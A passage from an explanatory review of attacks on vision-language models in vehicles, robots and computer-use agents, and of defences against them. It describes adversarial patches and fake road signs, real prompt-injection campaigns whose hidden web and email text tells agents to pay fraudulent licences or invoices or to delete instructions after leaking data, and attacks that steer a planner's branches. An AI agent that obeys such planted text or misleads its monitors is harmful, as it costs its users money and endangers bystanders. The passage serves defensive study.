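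This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has *m* separate chances to record a sign on its approach, and the attack works at each with probability *x*. To hide a real sign, the attacker has to succeed every time. A fake sign has to fool the car only once:

P(real sign stays hidden) = xᵐ

P(fake sign is recorded) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If *x* is 0.5 and there are five chances, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and plants a fake one 97% of the time. A study that averaged over images would report a 50% success rate for both.

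Wang and colleagues applied a fuller version of these formulas to earlier attacks, using measurements at different distances. For attackers with full access to the detector, success at hiding stop signs fell from 47.5–87.1% to 5.2–45.1%. For one earlier study's attacks on detectors the attacker couldn't inspect, the formulas predicted 12.4% success at hiding signs and 64.2% success with fake signs. The formulas treat the chances as independent, so they probably exaggerate this difference. The tests on real cars covered only hidden signs, not the more worrying prediction about fake ones.

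Memory also doesn't fully explain the low success rate on real cars. The only car that an attack fooled had memory, while the only car without memory resisted every attack. A more basic reason is probably that the attackers had computed their stickers using other detectors.

The slow speed may have helped the cars as well. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph, so the cars in the test had far more chances to record each sign than they would in traffic. The attacks that succeeded changed a dashboard display, so a driver watching the road could still have stopped. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, from 2019, had already reported misleading a commercial sign reader in real driving conditions. The vulnerability is therefore real, but neither study shows a car driving itself through a junction.

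### Driving models that judge the whole scene

A VLM that writes a new recommendation for every image may have no record of objects in earlier images, whereas a conventional driving system can track objects across images because it keeps detection separate from planning.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three driving VLMs in the CARLA simulator. They put one computed patch on a bus shelter near a crossing to make the car accelerate towards a pedestrian, and another on a motorway billboard to make it turn into a concrete barrier. The models recommended the attacker's action in 73.5% to 76.0% of images, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without an attack.

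The wrong recommendations also persisted, typically for six to eight consecutive images sampled half a second apart. At 30 km/h, a car travels 25 metres in the first three seconds. Fernandez and colleagues doubt that filtering over time would help, because a filter that waited for three to five matching recommendations before acting would still pass on the attacker's command. The longest runs of errors came from LeapVAD, a model that consults a bank of remembered examples. The researchers attribute its persistence to that memory, which can preserve errors as easily as correct observations, as with fake road signs.

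LeapVAD's results at the crossing suggest another limit to tracking. The model mentioned the pedestrian or the crossing in 48.2% of images and recommended the dangerous action in 68.4%, so it did both in at least 16.6%. A tracker helps when a system has lost sight of a person, but in those images the model had apparently detected the hazard and still recommended driving on.

The study reports no collision rate, so it measures W and part of L but not the rest of the chain. *PhysPatch* (2025), another patch attack on multimodal driving models, covers less of the chain because its test set is the first image from each of 1,000 driving scenes. The simulated drone landing in the CHAI study is still one of the few tests that follow a VLM's wrong answer to a wrong physical outcome.

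In tests on driving planners that aren't VLMs, attacks succeeded far more often than they caused crashes. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch designed to cause collisions had an attack success rate of 100% against all four planners on one recorded drive. The collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3% for two of the planners and from 8.3% to 25.0% for a third. These rates are all multiples of one twelfth, so the test may have contained as few as 12 scenes, in which case each of the three planners had two extra collisions. A patch with a random texture also had a 100% success rate against one planner but didn't change its collision rate, so the success rate is a poor measure of danger. Over a larger set of drives, one planner came dangerously close to a collision in 22.8% of cases with the collision patch, up from 4.9% without it.

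### Attempts outside the laboratory

Criminals have begun to try similar attacks on software agents. In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a website that posed as documentation for a Python library. In text hidden from human visitors, the attacker told AI agents to clear an error by buying a licence for about $3, and the page included code to send the money in cryptocurrency. The attacker also asked human developers for the same payment in the visible part of the page, and had ten code repositories that led to similar sites.

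Zscaler tested the page on an agent that had a payment tool and no spending limit, but no real money. The agent paid when running on four of the 26 models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemini family. A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to make agents treat it as the official site. Two of the 26 models accepted it in some conditions, but none did when they could compare it with the genuine site. Before anyone loses money to that attack, a person still has to visit the recommended site and trust it.

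Nobody has shown that the first site took money from an agent. The attacker's wallet had received payments, but according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, none matched the small amount the site requested. Losses are still possible because the site also accepted cards, and card payments would not appear in the wallet. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, lists financial losses as a result of the campaigns, but Zscaler's own report documents none. Anyone counting incidents from the database would therefore record a successful theft when the evidence supports only an attempt.

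Other criminals are selling the means to make such attempts. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August on tools that the security company Proofpoint had found in underground forums. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes subscriptions, from about $150 a month, to software that hides instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. An invitation can appear in a victim's calendar without being accepted, and an assistant summarising the day's meetings may then read it. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and suggests that most criminals have had little reason to adopt them because deceiving people still works so well.

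By October, hidden instructions had turned up in ordinary fraud. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails aimed at both people and their AI assistants. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes false invoices for around $88,000 that Sublime Security observed on 22 October. The senders posed as company founders or chief executives, wrote mainly to financial controllers, and added invisible text for any agent that might process the message. Both articles describe attempts. If a company had paid one of those invoices, an investigator would have to establish whether the hidden text deceived an agent or the visible text deceived a person.

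A wider search suggests that advanced attacks were still rare in the spring. In April, Google looked for known injection patterns on the public web, using a collection of two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. A small number of the injections tried to make an AI system send out private data. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes a passage that reports few advanced attacks and concludes that attackers had not yet used published research at scale. The search left out social media and could not cover private inboxes, where the October attempts appeared.

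All these attempts use text that software reads as text, rather than a computed image, a forged alert or a printed sign. Much of the text sits outside the visible page or is white on a white background, so an agent that worked only from screenshots would not see it. Even the malicious advertisements that Proofpoint describes can hide the instruction in an image's written description without changing the image. Real attacks so far therefore support concern about agents that obey what they read, but they provide little evidence of how often criminals would succeed by deceiving a model's vision.

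None of these studies and security reports documents a confirmed case of an attacker outside a research test using a deceptive sign, patch or object to make a model-driven car, drone or robot hurt someone. Few such machines rely on a VLM or VLA yet, so attackers have few targets. An attack could also escape notice, because a crash investigator might mistake a computed patch for an advertisement. Digital attacks can be hard to trace too. In one calendar invitation that Proofpoint found, the attacker told the agent to delete the instruction once it had sent the data.

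### Digital and physical harm

Digital damage is often easier to undo than physical damage. A user can restore a deleted file from a backup or cancel a hotel booking, but nobody can take back a leaked message, and a cryptocurrency payment is normally final. Li and colleagues contrast harmful text with a misapplied surgical tool or a car that fails to respond to a pedestrian, because no filter can correct the result of those errors afterwards.

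Software can complete a harmful action in seconds, before the user looks at the screen. But most digital tasks can wait, so delaying actions until someone approves them is a safeguard that causes little inconvenience for many software agents. A bank transfer held for an hour, for example, is only a nuisance. For many physical machines, delay is dangerous. A car approaching a crossing has to act within a second or two, and braking for no reason can also cause a crash.

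A digital attacker can reach more targets than a physical one, because the same email can go to many agents. A printed sign affects only the vehicles that pass it, and somebody has to put it up. This difference is smaller when many vehicles run the same software. Other cars of the same model might also miss the stop sign that one commercial car missed in every run, and an attacker could print it again for another junction.

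The victim of a digital attack is usually the person or company that chose to use the agent and decided what it could access, though others can also suffer, such as people whose private emails it leaks. Physical attacks put far more bystanders at risk, such as pedestrians and warehouse workers, who have no say in which model controls the vehicle coming towards them. Most criminals also gain less from physical attacks, because a crash usually doesn't make them money. This probably helps explain why the first real attempts targeted wallets and inboxes, but it is unlikely to deter an attacker who wants to injure someone.

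## Defences in the model, the software and the machine

A defence can reduce the risk at any step from a wrong output to harm. A more robust model makes fewer wrong decisions, and software can block some of those it still makes. A machine can also have sensors and brakes that work whatever the model decides.

### Encoders that resist small changes

In adversarial training, developers attack a model while they train it. At each step they compute the perturbation that does the most damage, then adjust the model to give the right answer anyway:

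min over θ of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, c, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights and L is its error relative to the right answer y, given the image x and the text c. The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who may change each colour value by at most ε.

Developers often train only the image encoder this way and then put it into an existing model. The language model must still work with the new encoder's embeddings, so methods such as FARE keep them close to the original ones. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that this constraint limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead trained the open VLM LLaVA around AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder already trained under attack on a web-scale collection of captioned images.

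The table shows averages with no attack and under a strong white-box attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The caption score measures agreement with human-written captions.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Caption score, no attack | Caption score, attacked | Correct answers, no attack | Correct answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
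| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, rest of model also trained under attack | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The best encoders reduced accuracy on ordinary images only slightly, but the attack still removed between 39% and 50% of the correct answers. The encoder has to be made robust first, because when Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to LLaVA with its standard encoder, accuracy without an attack fell to 36.5%, and the attack still reduced it to zero.

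The loss in accuracy is larger for reading. On questions about text in photographs, accuracy without an attack was 42.9% with the standard encoder, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 31.0% with FARE. A computer-use agent constantly has to read small text, so a loss like FARE's could make it much less useful.

Most of these attacks only tried to make the output wrong. In a smaller test with 25 images, the attacker tried to force a particular caption, which is closer to forcing a tool call. The attack almost always worked on the standard model and mostly worked on FARE at the larger limit, but it mostly failed on the models built on AdvXLCLIP-L. None of the models could use tools, so the effect on harmful actions is unknown.

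Adding random noise to each image before the model processes it is a defence that takes less computation. The noise disrupts an attacker's finely tuned perturbation but changes little in how the encoder represents an ordinary photograph. It raised the standard model's scores under attack to roughly those of the robust models, even when the attacker had prepared for noise in general. It did not improve scores against attackers with full knowledge of the defence.

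Robot models can also have more robust encoders. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) retrains the image encoder on scenes with adversarial patches and reports that this reduces the patches' effect. It also warns that a training patch could make the encoder worse if it happens to cover an important object.

None of this helps much against a forged alert or a false road sign, which the model reads correctly.

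### Guarantees against patches

Adversarial training lowers the success rate of the attacks that researchers have tried, but a new attack might succeed more often. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within stated limits. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extended certification from image labels to robot movements.

The defence assumes that the patch fits inside a square of known maximum size, though it could be anywhere in the image. It uses a set of blank masks, arranged so that at least one of them would completely hide any such patch. It applies one mask to the image and predicts the robot's movement. Then it adds each second mask in turn and predicts the movement again. One of those second masks must hide the patch, so at least one of the predictions is free of the attacker's influence. If every prediction is close to the first one, the first must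 be close to the attack-free prediction, and the robot can carry out the first predicted movement.

Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the test for mask i is

max over j of d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) / Qᵢⱼ ≤ τ

Aᵢ is the movement with mask i, Aᵢⱼ is the movement with masks i and j, and d is the distance between the two movements. Q measures how much that pair of masks changes the movement in ordinary scenes, and τ is the tolerance.

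On LIBERO's simulated tasks with patches in view, robots using the defence completed 83.5% to 94.0% of tasks, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues call a run a certified success if the robot completes the task and every decision passes the test, and 61.8% to 94.0% of all runs met that standard. In ten trials per condition, a real arm running the model π0.5 succeeded nine times with no patch, four times with the patch and six times with the patch and the defence. Three of those six successes were certified. The real-robot result is much weaker evidence than the simulation because two extra successes in ten trials could easily be luck.

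The proof shows only that a certified movement is close to one the model would have made with the patch hidden, and that movement may still be bad. For example, if the robot would have knocked over a cup anyway, a movement that knocks it over can be certified. The proof doesn't cover a patch above the size limit, or two patches too far apart for one mask to hide. When no mask passes the test, the robot still acts, using the best uncertified movement it has found.

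In the main experiments, the researchers set the tolerance so that at least half of the runs without an attack should pass. A looser tolerance would accept more normal runs but let the robot's movement differ more from the attack-free one.

The method takes a lot of computation because each decision needs many predictions. With 64 masks, one of the settings tested, a decision takes about 65 masked predictions if the first mask passes, and could take more than 4,000 if none does. A computer can run many of them in parallel, but few robots carry enough computing power to do this.

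The proof doesn't depend on what the patch contains, so in principle it also covers a small written note. However, the same masks would hide a genuine warning of that size, and the defence can't distinguish one from the other.

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers no such proof but needs fewer predictions. The defence looks for parts of the image that hold the model's attention for longer than expected, after discounting the robot's own arm and gripper, whose position is known. It tries several local edits on each suspicious region and keeps one that draws attention away from the region without making the model less certain about its next movement. With one type of patch in view, the defence raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0% to 52.9%. Across four types of patch, the success rate with the defence was between 38.3% and 54.6%, so at least 45% of tasks still failed. Each decision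 took 0.55 seconds on average.

### Steering a model's internal activity

Another kind of defence changes the model's internal values while it writes its answer. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, introduced ASTRA, which was built to stop jailbreaks. They made 16 altered images that cause harmful answers, then hid random parts of each to find which parts mattered most. The difference between the model's internal values with and without those parts gives a direction, v, associated with harmful answers.

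While the model writes, ASTRA checks how far its current internal values h point in that direction and subtracts a matching amount:

h ← h − α · max(cos(h − h₀, v) · ‖h‖, 0) · v/‖v‖

Here h₀ is the average of h over many ordinary inputs, cos measures how closely two directions agree, and α sets the strength. If h doesn't lean towards v, the maximum is zero and nothing changes, so the defence barely degrades ordinary answers. On the VLM Qwen2-VL, the time per token rose from 27.4 to 28.0 milliseconds, compared with 245 milliseconds for a rival defence that has to generate nine answers.

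Without ASTRA, altered images made Qwen2-VL give harmful answers in 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the size of the changes, compared with 5% to 18% with ASTRA. But when the attacker knew the defence and computed new images against it, the rate rose again to between 58% and 69%, so almost all the protection was lost. MiniGPT-4 kept most of its protection in the same test, with rates of 14% to 25%, compared with 45% to 54% when undefended. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says more generally that defences based on prompts or further training remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them.

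ASTRA might also have little to detect in an operational hijacking, because the unwanted action is often one that safeguards allow. A developer could look for a direction associated with following instructions from an image, but the ASTRA experiments measured only harmful text.

### Signs that a vehicle has to obey

Training a model to treat text in a scene as information, never as an order, would address misplaced authority more directly. Burbano and colleagues list as future work a version of this in which developers discourage the model from recognising text in images at all. Simple instructions, such as the safety-priority prompt in MMA-SafetyBench, already help in some settings.

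On a road, however, strangers are sometimes entitled to give orders, so Burbano and colleagues argue against two obvious defences. The first is to authenticate instructions, so that a machine obeys only people on a list. That can work for a household smart speaker, because everyone who may give it orders is known in advance. It fails on a public street or in a disaster zone, because nobody can list every road worker, police officer or rescuer a vehicle might meet.

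The second defence is to filter out text before the model processes the image. A car with such a filter would miss a sign held by a road worker directing traffic around a hole. Driverless cars already have trouble with such workers, according to Burbano and colleagues, and a filter would make this worse. Filtering suits tasks that never require reading, such as sorting unlabelled parts with a robot arm.

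The proposed alternative to authentication is for the machine to judge whether an instruction is appropriate, given its physical state, surroundings and mission. A sign telling a car to drive on is inappropriate while people are crossing, whoever put it up. This approach has an advantage over authentication because the car can observe the pedestrians but not who owns the sign.

Their experiments show that models can sometimes make this judgement. GPT-4o ignored signs telling it to go in two driving scenes with pedestrians on the crossing. But changing the colours reversed one of those decisions, and in the hallway test the model followed a sign despite describing the danger. Asking the same model to decide whether an instruction is appropriate therefore gives weak protection, because the sign can influence the judgement as well as the action. A separate check that never receives the sign's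 text, such as a distance sensor, would be harder to influence.

Even a perfect check of whether instructions are appropriate would miss some attacks. The false label in the drone-tracking task contained no instruction to check, and the real police car in one scene was unmarked. Reading the name on a car is a sensible way to identify it, but the model erred by relying on text that anyone can print. An attacker could also choose an instruction that suits the situation, such as a false detour at a real building site, and the car would drive safely and lawfully to the wrong place.

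A vehicle could slow down for anybody's sign, but follow a sign telling it to proceed only if other sensors showed that the way was clear. This would have stopped the hallway attack. It would also let anybody with a printed sign bring traffic to a halt, and it would cause trouble when a road worker waves cars past a red light. Judging the situation therefore seems most useful for ruling out immediately dangerous actions, but it can't determine who has authority.

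### Permissions and confirmation

Software defences limit what a model can do if it is deceived. The simplest is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent with a spending limit of $20, for example, can't pay an invoice for $88,000, however convincing the invoice is.

Least privilege works well with tool calls because their meaning is clear. A program can read the recipient's address in a call to send an email and block the call if the address isn't on an approved list. Clicks are much harder to control because their coordinates don't show what is being clicked. For browser agents, a partial solution is to inspect the requests that the browser sends to websites. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that desktop programs have no such common channel where a check could intercept every action. A company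 can still give a desktop agent its own account with no saved passwords or payment cards, which limits the damage whatever the agent clicks on.

Some tasks need dangerous permissions. For example, an assistant that answers email has to be able to send it. Developers can reduce the risk by requiring the user's confirmation before actions that are hard to undo. In some of the audio attacks described earlier, the model Voxtral-Mini generated a confirmation request before sending an email, which interrupted the attack. This was lucky, because a model hijacked by a recording may not generate one. For confirmation to be dependable, the software that executes the action has to request it.

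The person confirming an action also needs accurate information about it. Software can display an email's recipient and attachments, but for a click it may have only the coordinates and the deceived model's description. A user who has approved forty harmless steps will probably approve the next one without reading it, so confirmation is best kept for payments, deletions and messages to new recipients. Confirmation works poorly for physical machines, because nobody can approve each movement of a robot arm.

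### Plans made before the agent reads the screen

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, gives stronger protection against injected instructions by using two models. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes it, a privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content, such as emails and web pages, but can't use any tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from.

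Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address given in a colleague's document. The agent's plan is to extract the address and then send the report. If an attacker has added an instruction to the document to delete the user's files, the files are not deleted, because the plan has no such step and the model that reads the instruction has no tools. If the attacker has replaced the address, the plan does include sending the email, but the address is labelled as coming from an untrusted document, so a policy can block the email.

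CaMeL blocked nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark where text-based agents use tools such as email and calendars. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that it was much more secure there than simpler defences, such as repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. CaMeL still needs someone to write good policies. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises its policies as "temporally local", meaning that they govern individual moments in a task more easily than the order of events across the whole task.

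Foerster and colleagues applied this design to computer use, even though an agent normally needs a new screenshot before it can choose its next click. Their planner writes out in advance what to do in each situation that might arise. When the plan runs, a quarantined VLM first describes the screen. A second query checks the description against a condition, such as whether a login page is showing, and returns only true or false. The interpreter then follows the matching branch, and the planner never receives anything from the screen.

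These plans are far more complicated than those for AgentDojo, averaging 41 tool calls, 40 branches and 213 lines of code, compared with five tool calls, four branches and 52 lines. The researchers mention that a user could inspect the plan before it runs, but few users would read that much code for a small task such as changing a font.

The defence substantially reduces the number of tasks completed. The paper reports that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. This figure is based on 109 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defence. With it, at least one of five attempts succeeded on 62 of them (57%), but the first attempt succeeded on only 31 (28%). Making five attempts helps only if there is a way to identify a successful one and the failed ones have done no damage.

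For UI-TARS, a small open model, the paper reports a 19% relative improvement in tasks completed, from 24.4% to 29.0%. The higher figure allows three attempts, and both include 30 tasks that the benchmark counts as successes by default. With one attempt and without those 30 tasks, the defended agent completed 15.0%, while the undefended agent's score works out at about 17.7%. The defence therefore appears to reduce this model's performance slightly. The defended agent also used 1.88 times as many tokens.

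The agent that was downloading invoices when a forged disk warning appeared has no step in its plan for disk faults, so the warning can't make it press the reset button. However, the plan probably does have a step for closing pop-ups, which an attacker can exploit. In this attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, the attacker deceives the quarantined model about what is on the screen, and the interpreter then follows a legitimate branch of the plan to the wrong place.

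The researchers tested two versions of the attack. In one, an advertisement looked like a cookie consent notice, and the agent clicked on it and landed on the attacker's site. In the other, a computed pattern in an advertisement made the quarantined model return the wrong position for a button. As defences, the researchers compared the model's answer with the page's underlying code and asked a second model to check it. The code comparison stopped the false notice in one type of advertisement but missed it in another. The second model couldn't reliably catch false notices without also rejecting many real ones, and the computed pattern got past both checks. With the second model added, the system used 6.57 times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

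CaMeL blocks orders from strangers, because the planner never receives them, but false beliefs about the screen can still lead to harmful actions. An attacker who exploits those beliefs can use only actions that are already in the plan. Sending the agent to the wrong website takes one deception in a routine step that nearly every plan contains, while redirecting a bank transfer would take several, each fitted to that particular plan.

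### Independent checks on a machine

A robot can't fix its plan in advance to the same extent, because objects slip and people walk past. But checks can limit its movements regardless of the model's reasoning. Li and colleagues describe two groups of such checks, which differ mainly in speed.

The slow group runs about once a second and uses language models to interpret the situation. RoboGuard, for example, turns a written rule such as keeping away from a laptop into a logical condition that must always hold, in this case a minimum distance between the gripper and the laptop. Other monitors check recent images for signs that a task has gone wrong, then stop the robot or ask for a new plan. Because these monitors often rely on VLMs, the sign or patch that deceived the robot's model might also deceive the monitor.

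The fast group runs up to about 100 times a second and doesn't interpret meaning at all. A system called AEGIS defines a set of safe movements, Ω, and replaces the model's movement u with the nearest safe one:

a = the movement in Ω that minimises ‖a − u‖²

If u is already safe, nothing changes. If u would take the arm through a person's hand, the arm instead follows the closest path that stays a safe distance from the hand. This works whatever patch caused the bad movement, as long as the system has the hand's correct position. Li and colleagues note that a VLM may help to define the limits of the safe set, and in that case an attacker who hides the hand from the VLM could also remove it from the safety check.

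The fast check should therefore have its own source of information. On the warehouse cart, a laser or ultrasonic sensor could measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and cut the motor when it is too short. Neither a notice on a shelf nor a pattern computed for the camera would affect such a sensor. Other sensors have weaknesses too, and Burbano and colleagues cite attacks that feed false points to laser scanners. But the attacker would have to deceive both the camera and the second sensor at once. Comparing their readings could also reveal the attack.

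Limits on force and speed help when every sensor has missed the danger. A controller can make an arm behave as though a spring and a damper connected it to its target:

F = K(x_target − x) − Bv

K is the stiffness of the spring, B the strength of the damping, x the arm's position and v its velocity. With a low K, an arm that unexpectedly runs into a person pushes only gently, even if the model has placed the target on the other side of them. Lowering the speed also helps, since halving it cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter.

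None of these checks takes the task into account. A distance sensor won't stop an arm from dropping food into a rubbish bin, a drone from following the wrong car or a car from running a stop sign at an empty junction. The checks can also interfere with normal work, which Li and colleagues call over-refusal. A cautious filter blocks movements that would have been safe, and repeated corrections push the robot into positions that its training didn't cover, so it fails more tasks. A robot that hands tools to people has to come close to their hands, which a wide safety margin would prevent.

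Monitors can also check the model's internal values for signs of a problem, as the backdoor detectors described earlier do. They may detect a failure before it is visible in the robot's movements, but the robot still needs a safe action to take next.

### Delay and the limits of stopping

A check is useful only if it finishes in time. If a machine moves at speed v, takes a time t to detect the danger and then brakes with deceleration b, it needs a distance of

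d = vt + v²/(2b)

Suppose the warehouse cart moves at two metres per second and brakes at one metre per second squared. With a sensor that reacts in a hundredth of a second, it stops in 2.02 metres. A check that takes 0.55 seconds, like the patch removal in *RECLAIM*, increases the stopping distance to 3.1 metres, and a monitor that takes a full second increases it to four. The cart would stop short of a person three metres ahead only with the fast sensor. Zhu and colleagues present their decision time as an advantage, and it is about 77% shorter than that of the rival patch remover they tested. That delay may be acceptable for an arm that can pause between movements, but it is too long for one that has to react to a moving hand.

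Stopping is itself an action with consequences, so an emergency stop does not remove the need to choose a safe action. A cart can usually stop safely because it stays upright and nothing is following it closely. A car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than if it had kept moving. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and a robot arm that locks in place may keep a person's hand trapped. A surgical robot may have to finish closing a blood vessel before it can safely let go.

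A stop that is easy to trigger also gives attackers another target. Someone who wants to block a warehouse or a road could do so with just a false obstacle or a sign that triggers the monitor. FreezeVLA showed that an attack can be designed solely to cause inaction.

Designers therefore have to choose a safe fallback for each machine and each situation. A car might slow down and pull over, a drone might hover and then land at a site chosen before take-off, and a robot arm might go limp enough for a person to push it away. The fallback must not depend on the model that may have been deceived, even to find a place to pull over or land.

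Driving more slowly makes all of this easier, although the cart then moves fewer pallets. At one metre per second, the cart stops in 1.5 metres even with the monitor that takes a full second, so there is time for both a check that interprets the scene and one that only measures distance.
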